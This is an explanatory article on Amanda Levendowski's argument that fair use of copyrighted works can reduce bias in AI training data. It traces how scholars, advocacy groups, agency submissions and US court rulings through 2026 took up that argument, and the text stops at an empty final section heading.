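# Amanda Levendowski's argument that fair use can reduce AI bias, and its reception in generative AI copyright debates

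## What Levendowski argued in 2018

Amanda Levendowski, a legal scholar then teaching at New York University School of Law, argued in 2018 that US copyright law makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more biased than they need to be, and that fair use, an exception within that law, could make them less biased. The argument appeared in the *Washington Law Review* as *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*. Bias here means systematic skew in how a system represents or treats groups of people, such as when a face recogniser errs most often on darker-skinned women or a language tool associates women with housework. Scholars had already attributed such bias to homogeneous teams of engineers, flawed algorithms and incomplete datasets, and Levendowski argued that copyright law was another cause.

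### Training data, copies and fair use

The AI systems Levendowski discusses learn from examples, called training data. An engineer who wants a program to recognise cats gives it thousands of pictures, usually with labels, instead of writing a description of a cat. The program adjusts itself until it can pick out the features that the cat pictures share. Gaps in the training data therefore limit what the program learns. Levendowski imagines a set of photographs that contains only tortoiseshell cats. The program may learn to identify cats by their mix of black, orange and cream fur, and then label a brindled dog as a cat.

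Most useful examples are works that somebody wrote, photographed or recorded, and a developer normally has to copy them to train on them. US law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, so this copying may infringe. In 2018 no court had decided whether it does, or even whether a copy made for training counts as a "copy" under the statute (one that exists for a moment in a computer's memory may not), and rulings on AI training came years later. In the meantime, a developer who guessed wrong could face ruinous damages. *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI*, an early notice of the article from Authors Alliance, puts the maximum statutory damages at $150,000 per infringed work.

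Fair use is the US rule that some copying of protected works without permission is lawful. Justice Story laid its foundations in an 1841 ruling, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the Copyright Act in 1976. Section 107 of the Act, in the official text on govinfo, lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of suitable purposes. It then gives courts four factors to consider:

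1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, where courts usually look at whether it is factual or creative, published or unpublished;
3. how much of the work the copier took, and how substantial that part is;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four factors together. The first depends heavily on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose or has a different character from the original. The word "transformative" does not appear in the Act.

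### Biased, low-friction data

This legal uncertainty creates what Levendowski calls friction. A large company can license works, or take the risk and pay lawyers, but a small developer tends to use material that is easy to get and unlikely to provoke a lawsuit. When such material is also demonstrably skewed, Levendowski calls it biased, low-friction data (BLFD).

The leading example is the Enron emails. In 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put online about 1.6 million messages between employees of Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud scandal. The emails are still under copyright, although people often say they are in the public domain. But a former Enron employee is unlikely to sue, and by 2018 nobody had sued over the emails' use as training data. An MIT professor bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000 and released a machine-readable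 version, which became a standard resource for building tools such as spam filters. The people who wrote the emails all worked for one Texas oil-and-gas business, and they do not represent the population by region, class, race or gender. Some researchers use the emails specifically to study gender and power at work.

Old books carry no copyright risk, and sites such as Project Gutenberg offer them in machine-readable form. When Levendowski was writing, the public domain consisted mostly of works published before 1923, from a literary canon that was "wealthier, whiter, and more Western" than today's. An AI assistant trained only on those books would miss the modern meaning of "queer". The word meant strange or odd until, on Levendowski's account, the Marquess of Queensberry used it in 1894 as a slur against gay men, and it was later reclaimed as a term of empowerment. The assistant could not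 usefully answer a teenager who asked whether she might be queer, and would not recognise the acronym LGBTQ. US works of that period leave copyright 95 years after publication, so the cut-off has moved forward a year every January since 2019 and is now 1931, which is still much too early to include the reclaimed meaning.

Wikipedia is newer and broader, and its volunteers publish under a Creative Commons licence, which gives the public permission in advance to reuse the text. A 2011 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, found that 8.5% of editors were women, and Levendowski cites a later estimate of about 16% in a footnote. This imbalance affects the content. Biographies of women are more likely than biographies of men to lack important information, and editors also use different language about women. When Levendowski was writing, Wikipedia had an article of nearly 4,000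 words on the American football player Rob Gronkowski but no article on Stanleyetta Titus, a suffragist and one of the first women admitted to the New York state bar.

These examples show fairly well that low-risk sources are skewed, each in its own way, but they are weaker evidence that developers use them because of copyright. The Enron collection is one of the very few large sets of real emails, so a developer with no fear of copyright suits might well have used it anyway. Wikipedia is also attractive because it is large, well organised and easy for a machine to read. Levendowski offers no survey of developers and no case of a project that dropped a better dataset on legal advice, so the size of copyright's effect can only be inferred.

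### word2vec and the locked dataset

The article opens with word2vec, a toolkit that Google released in 2013. It turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear around it. Subtracting the vector for Beijing from the vector for China gives a result close to Poland minus Warsaw, because both differences capture the relation of country to capital. In 2016, researchers from Boston University and Microsoft Research found that the same arithmetic paired man with computer programmer and woman with homemaker. A search engine that relies on such vectors might reproduce this gender stereotype by ranking programmers with male-sounding names above the rest.

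Google had trained word2vec on the Google News corpus, a large collection of news articles. It had negotiated licences with news agencies after Agence France-Presse sued it for infringement in 2005, so using the articles carried little legal risk for Google. It released the toolkit but not the corpus, so outsiders could not check whether a particular newspaper or reporter was the source of the stereotypes, or add other articles and train again. The researchers who had found the stereotypes complained that the closed corpus made it impractical to reduce them during training. The remaining option was to adjust the finished vectors, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, reports doubt that such repairs can remove bias.

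Levendowski blames copyright for Google's decision but quotes no statement from the company about its reasons. The textbook also blames copyright, but it gives the corpus as an example of data that is not low-friction, whereas Levendowski classes it as biased, low-friction data (BLFD). Both descriptions are defensible because friction depends on who holds the licence.

Copyright also hinders outside scrutiny in other ways. Researchers can sometimes reverse engineer a system by studying its inputs and outputs to work out how it operates. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a federal appeals court accepted copying code for that purpose as fair use. But the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 created liability for breaking the technical locks on protected works. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, but by 2018 nobody had asked for one to test AI systems for bias.

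Publishing the evidence is also risky. In 2016, the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, wrongly flagged black defendants twice as often as white ones. The tool's maker disputed the method. ProPublica could release its data because they came from public records. Levendowski points out that releasing the evidence could have drawn threats of an infringement suit if it had been a set of photographs scraped from a website.

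The remaining way to reduce bias is competition, but large companies have a major advantage in getting training data. Facebook collects it from users in exchange for a service. IBM buys access, and one of its cancer-research partnerships was worth $50 million. A newcomer trying to win customers with a fairer product could do neither and would fall back on biased, low-friction data (BLFD).

### Why copyrighted works would help

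Levendowski gives four reasons to expect less biased systems if developers could use copyrighted works freely. First, adding other works would dilute the biased, low-friction data (BLFD) in a dataset. Second, once somebody has found a blind spot, such as word2vec's gender stereotypes, the developer could add works chosen to balance it. Third, more training data can improve performance. Levendowski cites Chen Sun and colleagues, who found in 2017 that performance on image tasks rises with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each doubling brings roughly the same gain. Fourth, many would-be developers cannot gather enough material without other people's works. A face detector, for instance, needs more photographs than most newcomers could take.

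Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Adding works dilutes bias only if they are skewed differently from the existing ones. The finding about size concerns overall accuracy, which can improve while the remaining errors still fall mostly on one group. The point about quantity concerns who can build a system at all. Choosing works to fill a known gap addresses bias most directly, but someone has to recognise the gap and choose well, which Levendowski calls "no short order".

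### The fair use analysis

To assess whether such copying is lawful, Levendowski works through the four fair use factors, drawing on cases about earlier technologies that copied entire works.

The main authority on the purpose and character of the use is the Google Books case. Google had scanned more than twenty million books without permission or payment, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2015), and let the public search them and see short snippets. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that this was fair use. According to the summary in Stanford's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.*, the court found that the purpose was highly transformative, the display of text was limited, and the snippets were no significant substitute for the books. Google's profit motive did not change the result. Levendowski sees the same kind of change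 in purpose in AI training. People read a novel for its expression, while a training program extracts facts from it about how people use language. Similarly, a selfie becomes data about the human face. Other scholars had already called such uses "nonexpressive".

Levendowski's second argument under this factor is specific to bias. Levendowski suggests that copying works to reduce bias can itself be criticism of, and commentary on, people's implicit biases. This stretches the precedent, because the court in Google Books spoke of commentary on the original work, or information about it, and a developer who adds ten thousand novels to a dataset is not commenting on any of them.

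On the second fair use factor, the nature of the work, Levendowski relies on *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009). iParadigms runs Turnitin, which detects plagiarism by comparing new student papers with stored ones. Students sued over their stories and poems and lost. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the ruling of fair use, reasoning that the comparison had nothing to do with the creative side of the papers. Levendowski says the same of training on fiction, and applies the court's phrase "substantial public benefit" to datasets that reduce the weight of BLFD. This brings bias reduction into the legal argument as a public good. The court used the phrase when discussing purpose, according to York University's *“Fair Use” Helps in Battle Against Plagiarism of Student Papers*. In a 2019 review of the article for the online journal Jotwell, the legal scholar Michael W. Carroll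 objected that the second factor has traditionally concerned how much expression the copied work contains, and that turning it back to the copier's purpose gives that purpose "a second bite at the apple".

Copying a whole work counts against fair use but does not rule it out. Courts had accepted full copying where the purpose required it, most readily where the public never saw the full copy. Google Books showed users only snippets. HathiTrust, a digital library whose copying the Second Circuit approved in 2014, gave only page numbers in its text search results. TVEyes, a media-monitoring service, lost in the same court in February 2018 after letting subscribers watch clips of recorded television up to ten minutes long.

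Levendowski admits that this line of cases creates a difficulty for the argument. Companies rarely release their training data, and that secrecy strengthens their claim to fair use. Yet outsiders can audit or correct a dataset only if at least part of it is open. Levendowski replies that a published dataset would serve to expose bias and that nobody would open it to enjoy the works inside, but concedes that the TVEyes decision gives companies ample reason to keep their data closed. Carroll thought the harder question was how much could lawfully be published, and wanted to know where Levendowski would draw the line, which the article leaves unspecified. The proposal to let developers train on more works therefore has a stronger legal basis than the proposal to let outsiders inspect the works they used.

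On the last factor, market harm, the Second Circuit had said in HathiTrust that lost licence fees count only when the use substitutes for the original, and Levendowski argues that training does not. Requiring licences would also favour incumbents, as the Google News deals showed. TVEyes is again a difficult precedent for her argument. The court accepted that the service had a transformative purpose but still ruled against it (Justia, *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.*, 2018), because TVEyes was "depriving Fox of licensing revenues from TVEyes or from similar entities" (quoted in U.S. Copyright Office, 2018). Levendowski answers that the service was valuable because it combined some 1,400 channels, which no single broadcaster could have offered, and that training sets likewise draw their value from variety.

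That answer works better for word2vec than for a program that writes stories. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel had argued in 2017 that the market factor should weigh against training on creative works when the resulting system makes competing ones. Carroll raised Sobel's point in a footnote to the review but was not persuaded. Levendowski mentions programs that imitate cartoons or paintings only in passing.

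### Limits and early reception

Levendowski acknowledges that copyrighted works can be biased too, and told Vice for *Copyright Law Makes Artificial Intelligence Bias Worse* that they "are not a panacea for AI bias." The stereotypes in word2vec came from the Google News corpus, which consisted of copyrighted works. A developer who wants to find out which works are less biased may also have to copy them first, which carries the same legal risk.

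Access to material does not guarantee representation. Voice assistants whose developers had modern material about women's health still failed at first on basic questions about menstruation or sexual assault. Apple's Siri, for example, recognized a user's report of a heart attack but not a report of a rape. Levendowski also accepts that not every training copy is transformative, so a court could treat an effort to correct bias differently from ordinary commercial training.

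Lawful uses of data can still be wrong. Levendowski's examples include a researcher who published data scraped from 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, and another who, without asking transgender people, trained face recognition on videos they had made to document their transitions. Levendowski also cites the critic Nabil Hassein, who argued that black people would gain nothing from face recognition that identifies them more accurately, given who controls it. More representative training data could make such a system more harmful, and fair use does not resolve that objection.

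Carroll found the article generally persuasive but its fair use analysis "a little thin". The machine-learning works *Patterns, predictions, and actions* and *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a dataset survey, cite Levendowski's account of the problem and repeat the Enron example. Neither tests whether more copyrighted data would make a system less biased.

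## How the argument was carried over to generative AI

Levendowski wrote in 2018 mainly about systems that recognise, sort or rank things. Generative AI systems produce new text, images or music, and their developers train them on much larger collections, including a great deal of copyrighted material copied without permission. By the end of 2023 authors, artists, a photo agency, music publishers and *The New York Times* had sued over that copying. Defenders of fair use applied the existing argument that copyright makes AI more biased to the new systems, but used it to support a different conclusion.

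### *Fair Learning*

Levendowski's argument reached the generative AI debates through *Fair Learning*, a *Texas Law Review* article in which Lemley and Casey (2021) argued that developers should generally be free to train on copyrighted works. Their main theory is that copying a work for its facts should usually be fair use, because copyright protects expression and leaves facts and ideas free. Software for a self-driving car, for example, needs to identify the stop sign in a photograph, and the photographer's choice of lighting is irrelevant to that task. Lemley and Casey use bias as a supporting policy reason.

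Lemley and Casey use face recognition as their example. A program needs many faces from a group before it can tell members of that group apart, so it performs worse on small racial groups. They suggest building a bigger database, which would contain more faces from a small group even if the group's share stayed the same, or oversampling, which means including the group at more than its share of the population. They also expect a licensing rule to cause harm, because some owners would refuse or be impossible to find. The resulting gaps in the data would be "nonrandom", so the system's errors would skew in particular directions.

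Lemley and Casey write that Levendowski argues the point "convincingly", but they also strengthen it. Levendowski wrote that fair use "can, quite literally, promote creation of fairer AI systems." They quote that sentence in full, but just before it they give a shorter version in which they insert, in square brackets, that permissive fair use is "[necessary for]" fairer AI. That is a much stronger claim, and their own example doesn't support it. IBM and the MegaFace project both looked for more diverse faces and found them in a low-friction source, photographs that people had released under Creative Commons licences, so copyright had not stood in the way.

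Adding more faces to training data may also reduce bias less than it seems. Burk (2022), in *Racial Bias in Algorithmic IP*, distinguishes errors of accuracy from social discrimination and argues that correcting the first is unlikely to correct the second. Burk cites Levendowski in a footnote for the view that copyright both contributes to bias in training data and can reduce it.

The bigger obstacle to using *Fair Learning* today is a limit within its own argument. Lemley and Casey open with MuseNet, an OpenAI program that could rework a piece of music in another artist's style, and say that fair use becomes a "much tougher" question when a developer trains a system to copy expression, such as by writing a song in the style of Ariana Grande. They could treat such systems as exceptions in 2021, but the systems now at issue in the lawsuits write prose and make pictures.

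### From correcting a dataset to defending all training

As applied to generative AI, the argument starts from the reach of copyright, which covers almost everything people have written, drawn or recorded in the past century, whether or not they wanted protection. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, needs more of this material than any company could license owner by owner. If developers needed permission for every work, they would be limited to old books, openly licensed works and the catalogues of a few large sellers. Those sources over-represent some people and leave others out, and a model trained on them would pass that skew on to its users.

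The legal scholar Matthew Sag applied Levendowski's argument to generative AI in *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023). He was responding to the suggestion that developers could avoid copyright trouble by training only on public domain works and works whose owners had agreed. Very little of what people have produced since the Great Depression is in the public domain, and open licences often require crediting the author, which a language model cannot do. Citing Levendowski, Sag wrote that text from these sources alone would tend to encode the biases of a "distinctly unrepresentative set of authors".

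In this form, the argument no longer involves correcting anything. Levendowski's most direct remedy in 2018 was to find a gap in the data and add works chosen to fill it. Sag compares a whole collection that includes copyrighted works with one that doesn't, and holds that the second would be worse. A developer who relies on that comparison need not have looked for bias, picked any work because of it, or checked whether the finished model improved. Levendowski also expected extra works to dilute the biased ones in the 2018 article, so later writers shifted the emphasis more than they invented a new claim. The practical difference is still large, because an argument for copying particular works to fix a particular fault has become one for copying everything, including works that make the fault worse.

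Sag's sentence about unrepresentative authors is only a reason for rejecting one alternative. The article's legal case is based on the claim that models mostly learn abstractions and seldom memorise. Sag also recommends that developers keep detailed records of what they train on, which would ease the secrecy problem that Levendowski had left open.

The same idea has a narrower use in audits. In *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, Khan and Hanna (2022) trace the legal problems that arise at each stage of making a dataset. They observe that testing a dataset for bias may require access to the copyrighted works in it, and suggest that fair use could support researchers and auditors who need that access. This resembles the 2018 complaint about word2vec's closed corpus, and Levendowski's students later quoted the passage alongside Levendowski's own words. Because an auditor copies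 works to examine them and does not sell competing novels or pictures, a court could accept an audit as fair use and still reject commercial training. The argument for audits therefore offers little help to a company defending its own model.

In *Facilitative Fair Use*, published in the *Denver Law Review*, Mattioli proposes that courts presume training is fair when the resulting AI helps people create works or helps works reach an audience. A copyright owner could defeat the presumption with evidence that the AI's output replaces the originals in the market. Training on novels to write summaries and promotional copy would probably qualify, but training on well-known authors' novels to sell imitations of them would not.

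Mattioli calls Levendowski's article "groundbreaking" and extends it with a feedback loop. If a publisher picks out promising manuscripts with an AI tool trained mostly on books by white men, the tool may undervalue manuscripts by other people. The publisher then publishes fewer of their books, and the next tool is trained on an even narrower range of books. Mattioli argues that fair use can break the loop because it lets developers assemble representative collections. Licensing could not, because a developer might need hundreds of millions of works and would have to find and persuade every copyright owner.

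The loop is plausible, but Mattioli illustrates it with an imagined tool and offers no measurements from a real one. The loop also begins with copyrighted books. Mattioli points out that major publishers' lists are disproportionately white, so adding more of their books without any selection would reinforce the loop. Mattioli says that companies must actively curate their data, but a developer would qualify for the proposed presumption by showing that the AI spreads knowledge, whatever the make-up of the training data.

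### The 2024 zine

Authors Alliance's *Authors’ Abilities to Promote Progress* (2024) is a zine, or short booklet, that presents the argument to authors. Its full title begins *Putting the AI in Fair Use*. Mariah Johnson and Marcus Liou, student attorneys in a Georgetown University law clinic, made it under Levendowski's supervision. Authors Alliance represents authors who want to share their work widely, and the zine is meant to win over writers who are angry with AI companies. It opens with the class action in which Michael Chabon, Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors are suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

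Authors Alliance makes a general case for fair use, arguing that training is transformative because a model turns words into numbers and uses those numbers to predict further words. It adds that good training data serves "progress", the US Constitution's stated purpose for copyright. It lists less biased output as one of four benefits, along with better-informed content, more enjoyable creative tools, and quicker research and writing.

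Much of the evidence of bias predates generative AI. The zine reuses the examples of word2vec and Wikipedia, adding that the novelist Octavia Butler, who published *Parable of the Sower* in 1993, had no Wikipedia article until 2003, and then only a single sentence. That example is weaker than it looks, because Wikipedia only started in 2001. Johnson and Liou give a more recent example in *Introducing the Authors Alliance’s First Zine*, a blog post that accompanied the zine. They report that ChatGPT, when asked for letters of recommendation, described men with words such as "expert" and "reputable" and women with words such as "stunning" and "emotional". This shows a gender stereotype in a generative system's output, but not which training data produced it.

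The post also changes the meaning of Levendowski's main term. Johnson and Liou count "content scraped from the public internet" as biased, low-friction data (BLFD). Scraping means copying web pages in bulk with a program, and most of what it gathers is under copyright. Low friction had implied a low risk of lawsuits, but lawsuits now challenge scraping itself. The wider usage is partly defensible because the Enron emails were also copyrighted but unlikely to bring a suit, and the same was roughly true of web pages for years. That had changed by 2024, and the zine itself describes scraping without permission as legally untested.

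Once scraped pages count as BLFD, the remedy is harder to state, because copyright status no longer separates the skewed data from the works meant to correct it. Johnson and Liou in effect distinguish instead between web text and works by contemporary authors, which they say often reflect a richer range of perspectives, though they concede that recent works can be biased too. Their distinction depends on who wrote a work and how well, and a developer who scrapes everything within reach collects both kinds.

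The zine lists four ways companies can get training data. They can build a collection from their own users' posts, as Meta did with public Facebook and Instagram posts. They can buy licences, as when OpenAI offered news publishers between $1 million and $5 million. They can "borrow", the zine's term for scraping without permission. Or they can avoid the copyright problem by using public domain and openly licensed works, which include most of the original BLFD.

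The zine suggests that authors enlarge that last category by negotiating contracts that leave their works open to wider use, asking publishers to return rights, publishing under Creative Commons licences, and using a rule that lets authors reclaim transferred rights after at least 35 years. None of these steps relies on fair use. If enough authors joined in, openly licensed works would become more varied, and it would be harder to argue that developers must copy without permission to avoid bias. But a writer who lives on royalties has less reason to join than a salaried professor, so the new pool of works could easily be skewed in its own way.

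Authors Alliance cautions that changes in data cannot fully undo the harms that marginalized people face, and that diverse data does not address the lack of diversity among developers. Johnson and Liou add that many marginalized people may prefer to stay out of the datasets, a criticism they take from the scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann. They also quote Benjamin Sobel's view that fair use would excuse copying for the "sole purpose" of debiasing, a condition that general training does not meet.

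### Submissions to US agencies

Advocacy groups took up Levendowski's argument more readily than OpenAI, whose models it would protect. In October 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked whether existing law dealt adequately with AI that learns from copyrighted material. OpenAI's response, *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, is an early statement of the defence the company would later need in court. It argues that training is highly transformative, that models perform better with more data, and that a ruling against training would dramatically shrink the available datasets. It cites Sag and Sobel but not Levendowski, and it recommends large datasets to improve accuracy, without mentioning bias as a reason.

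Two groups that answered the same request did cite Levendowski. Watney (2020), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, uses the article to argue that legal uncertainty pushes developers towards poor data. Watney wrongly cites the Enron emails as public domain material. Engine (2020), which lobbies for startups, cites Levendowski indirectly, through the Vice article. Engine argues that recent works may be less biased than public domain works from a time when the country was less racially diverse and had greater gender disparity. It then goes further than the 2018 article, concluding that training should not count as infringement at all, so developers would never need a fair use defence.

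By 2023, when the US Copyright Office held its own inquiry into AI, the citation had become almost a formality. CCIA (2023), a computer and communications trade association, lists Levendowski's article in a footnote answering a question about relevant research. Its answer on fair use relies on earlier court rulings about search engines, Google Books and plagiarism detection. CCIA asks the Office to draw a "bright line" making any use of copyrighted works as machine learning data fair. Companies seem to have argued along similar lines. Mattioli summarises both Adobe and Stability AI, which makes image generators, as arguing that models learn facts, ideas or style from works without copying their expression. Neither summary mentions bias.

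### Who would gain from a licensing rule

The part of Levendowski's argument that carried over best is her point that large companies can get data more easily than newcomers. Lemley and Casey repeat it, warning that under a strict rule only companies such as Google or Facebook, which had already gathered data for other purposes, might be able to compete. Watney adds that a startup with enough data to launch a product can catch up by using the data its users generate, but that legal doubt about getting the initial data prevents this.

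Engine (2023) gave the Copyright Office figures for startup budgets and the cost of clearing rights. The average startup that has just raised its first outside money has about $55,000 a month for everything, including salaries. Engine takes its estimate of clearance costs from Sag's work on Google Books. Some 8.4 million books might still be under copyright, and at $200 each to identify the owner and negotiate, the cost would exceed a billion dollars before any royalties. A startup with a narrow product would need fewer works than Google did, so the figure is an upper range. Still, it shows that the cost of finding owners and negotiating with them can ruin a startup even when the licences themselves are cheap.

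The obvious reply is that the defendants in these suits are no longer newcomers. They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, which are among the largest AI firms in the world and have money for licences and lawyers. According to the zine, OpenAI can afford to "borrow" because it has Microsoft behind it, which partly supports this reply. In practice, rich companies have been the ones to copy first and litigate later, and a victory in court would spare them the largest bills.

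Defenders can reasonably answer that a favourable rule would be open to everyone, and that a licensing rule imposed now would most burden firms that have not yet trained a model. But fair use is a poor way to protect newcomers. Courts decide it case by case, and Engine itself warned in 2023 that one company's win would not protect the next. Lemley and Casey quote Lawrence Lessig's quip that fair use is the right to hire a lawyer. A small developer could copy the same books as OpenAI and still be unable to afford a legal defence.

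Free data would not remove other barriers to competition, such as the need for computing power. CCIA told the Copyright Office that its members rent out the computing power that many AI developers depend on, and that stricter copyright rules would reduce demand for it. Some of the largest technology companies would therefore profit from a more open market by renting computing power to their competitors.

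The link back to bias is the weakest part of the argument. For competition to make AI fairer, the firms that copyright keeps out must have fairer products, and customers must care enough to switch. The zine describes a hypothetical "less-biased upstart", and Watney imagines a startup that trains on Hollywood scripts. Engine's real examples include a chatbot that answers questions from vacation-rental guests. These examples give decent reasons to worry about copyright's effect on small companies, but little reason to expect those companies' products to be less biased than OpenAI's.

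## Whether reducing bias counts in a fair use case

None of the four statutory fair use factors mentions bias. In 2018 Levendowski based her argument for considering it largely on the phrase "substantial public benefit", from the ruling on plagiarism detection. The Supreme Court gave that argument a stronger basis in 2021, but scholars disagree about how judges should use it.

### Public benefit after *Google v. Oracle*

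Google copied part of Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, so that programmers who already knew Java could write apps for Android phones. Oracle sued and lost. Justice Breyer, writing for the majority, said that courts weighing the fourth factor, market harm, "must take into account the public benefits the copying will likely produce." He asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with new creative expression, and how they compare with the money the owner is likely to lose.

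Courts had considered public benefit in fair use cases since 1966, but they did not have to. Levendowski Tepski (2025), in *Fairer Public Benefit in Copyright Law*, argues that after *Google v. Oracle* they cannot avoid it. (This is the same Levendowski, publishing under a newer name.)

The argument for counting bias reduction is that if copying a wider range of works would make AI systems fairer, a judge has to weigh that fairness as a likely benefit of the copying. A stronger version is that fairer AI is a matter of human rights, important enough to justify the copying.

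This allows a developer to raise the argument, but the developer would still struggle to win with it. The word "likely" means the developer needs evidence, and one who has never measured a system's bias has none. Breyer's question about creative expression is also a problem, because a hiring tool that treats women fairly creates no new expression. Levendowski Tepski examined the main public benefit cases on new technologies and found five values in them: expression, knowledge, entertainment, competition and efficiency. Fairness is not one of them, so a lawyer would have to present reduced bias as serving one of the five, most plausibly knowledge, since a less biased system gives accurate information about more people.

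The Supreme Court has also become less generous to fair use claims since 2021. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) concerned Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph. The majority observed that although most copying turns out to be socially useful, that alone does not make it fair. This remark concerns the first factor, purpose, so Breyer's sentence about the fourth factor still stands. But it weakens Levendowski's 2018 suggestion that copying to reduce bias has a favoured purpose.

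### Sag's objection

Matthew Sag, who cited Levendowski in 2023 on the point that authors are unrepresentative, thinks judges should mostly stay out of questions about bias. In *Fairness and Fair Use in Generative AI* (2024), he argued that fair use should rest on principles drawn from copyright law itself, not primarily on broader ideas of the public interest.

Sag imagines a judge who tries to do the policy analysis properly. The judge would count higher productivity, new kinds of creativity, cheaper education and faster research as benefits of generative AI. The harms would include misinformation, leaks of private information, lost jobs, cultural sameness and the risk of human extinction. Sag also counts bias as a harm, because AI models can perpetuate and worsen the biases in their training data. In theory, a copyright ruling could then depend on whether the judge put the risk from AI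 at 1% or 0.00001%.

Sag finds the same problem on a smaller scale in the argument about bias. Someone might believe that training is fair use because it leads to more balanced data, but that training face recognition is not fair use because surveillance harms marginalised communities. Sag asks whether it should be lawful to scrape wildlife photos to identify zebras but not to do the same with human faces. Sag does not name Levendowski here, but she had argued for something close to both positions. Her *Resisting Face Surveillance with Copyright Law* (2022) proposes infringement suits against companies that scrape photographs for face surveillance.

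This objection is strong as a point about what judges are equipped to do, since a copyright trial is a poor place to find out whether a language model will make society fairer. It is less convincing as an account of existing law, because Breyer wrote in *Google v. Oracle* that courts "must" consider the public benefits of copying. Sag concedes in a footnote that the case suggests a broad policy role for fair use, but he answers that most of the majority's reasons show that Google's copying did not really substitute for Oracle's work. Those reasons were that programmers could carry over skills they had already learned, different programs could work together, the industry commonly reused such interfaces, and Google took only a small share of the code. His answer explains the result well enough, but courts are still instructed to consider public benefits.

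Sag's own defence of training rests on what he calls non-expressive use, meaning copying that does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience. Search engines and Turnitin, for example, copy works as an intermediate step, and their finished products contain little or none of the author's expression. Sag thinks training will generally qualify for the same reason, provided the model learns abstract patterns and does not reproduce the works.

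This is why Sag can accept that public domain and openly licensed works are unrepresentative without basing his legal argument on it. The skew is a good practical reason to want more data, but whether the copying is lawful depends on what happens to the authors' expression, and the answer is the same for a biased model and a fair one. A developer who wanted to correct word2vec would get all the protection they needed without having to prove that the correction worked, and so would a developer who never looked for bias. Bias has one small role in Sag's account. Developers have to analyse their training data for bias and toxic material before they train, and he points out that this is much more practical if they store copies.

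### Copying only to reduce bias

Benjamin Sobel's 2017 condition, copying for the "sole purpose" of debiasing, is much narrower, and copying to train a general-purpose commercial model plainly doesn't meet it. OpenAI trained its models to help people write, translate, program and look things up. Even if the extra books made the output less biased, that would be a side effect. Adding fairness as another aim would not help, because debiasing would still not be the sole purpose.

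Part of a developer's work could still meet the condition. Suppose a company finds that its finished model associates women with housework, and copies 10,000 novels chosen to correct this. Under *Warhol*, courts examine each use of a work separately, so a judge could find the copying for the correction fair without finding the original training fair. But the company would then sell the corrected model, and the novels might also make it better at writing fiction, so it is unclear whether debiasing would still be the only purpose.

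Sobel's condition is therefore close to the targeted correction that Levendowski proposed in 2018, but very little of what generative AI companies have copied would meet it.

### What the courts have decided

US judges have ruled on AI training in several cases, and none of the outcomes depended on bias.

In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training a large language model on books was fair use. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) describes both rulings as applying a long-standing rule about copying that does not pass on an author's expression. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup approved the training but not the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors offered too little evidence of harm to their market.

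Chhabria also rejected the idea that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology. He reasoned that if the companies need the books badly enough, they will find a way to pay for them. This challenges Levendowski's claim that developers without fair use will fall back on biased, low-friction data (BLFD). Unlike Meta, however, the small developers she worried about often cannot afford another option.

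Ross Intelligence was one of those small developers. The startup, which has since closed, trained a legal search tool on material derived from the headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a ruling) in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. In February 2025 the trial judge weighed the tool's possible public benefit against the harm to Thomson Reuters's market and ruled against Ross. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross's system was not generative, that the headnotes were not very creative, and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw.

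Ross's supporters argued on appeal that this result undermined the public interest in competition and innovation (*Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief*, 2025). The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed the result on 29 September 2026 (Authors Alliance, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, 2026). It was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, yet the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*). Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*).

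The ruling weakens Levendowski's hope that newcomers would compete by offering fairer products. A newcomer that trains on an incumbent's material and then competes with that incumbent is the easiest kind of defendant to accuse of market harm. A less biased legal search tool built in the same way would have faced the same problem.

The cases against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, add little to this question. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by artists in California, the judge narrowed the claims in October 2023 and let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024, but did not decide fair use either time. Getty Images sued Stability AI in the United States over more than 12 million photographs, and also sued in London. During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training happened in the UK, and in November 2025 the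 High Court rejected the remaining copyright claim. British law has only a limited exception for text and data mining and no general fair use defence, so a British court would have had no obvious way to weigh reduced bias as a public benefit.

### The New York litigation

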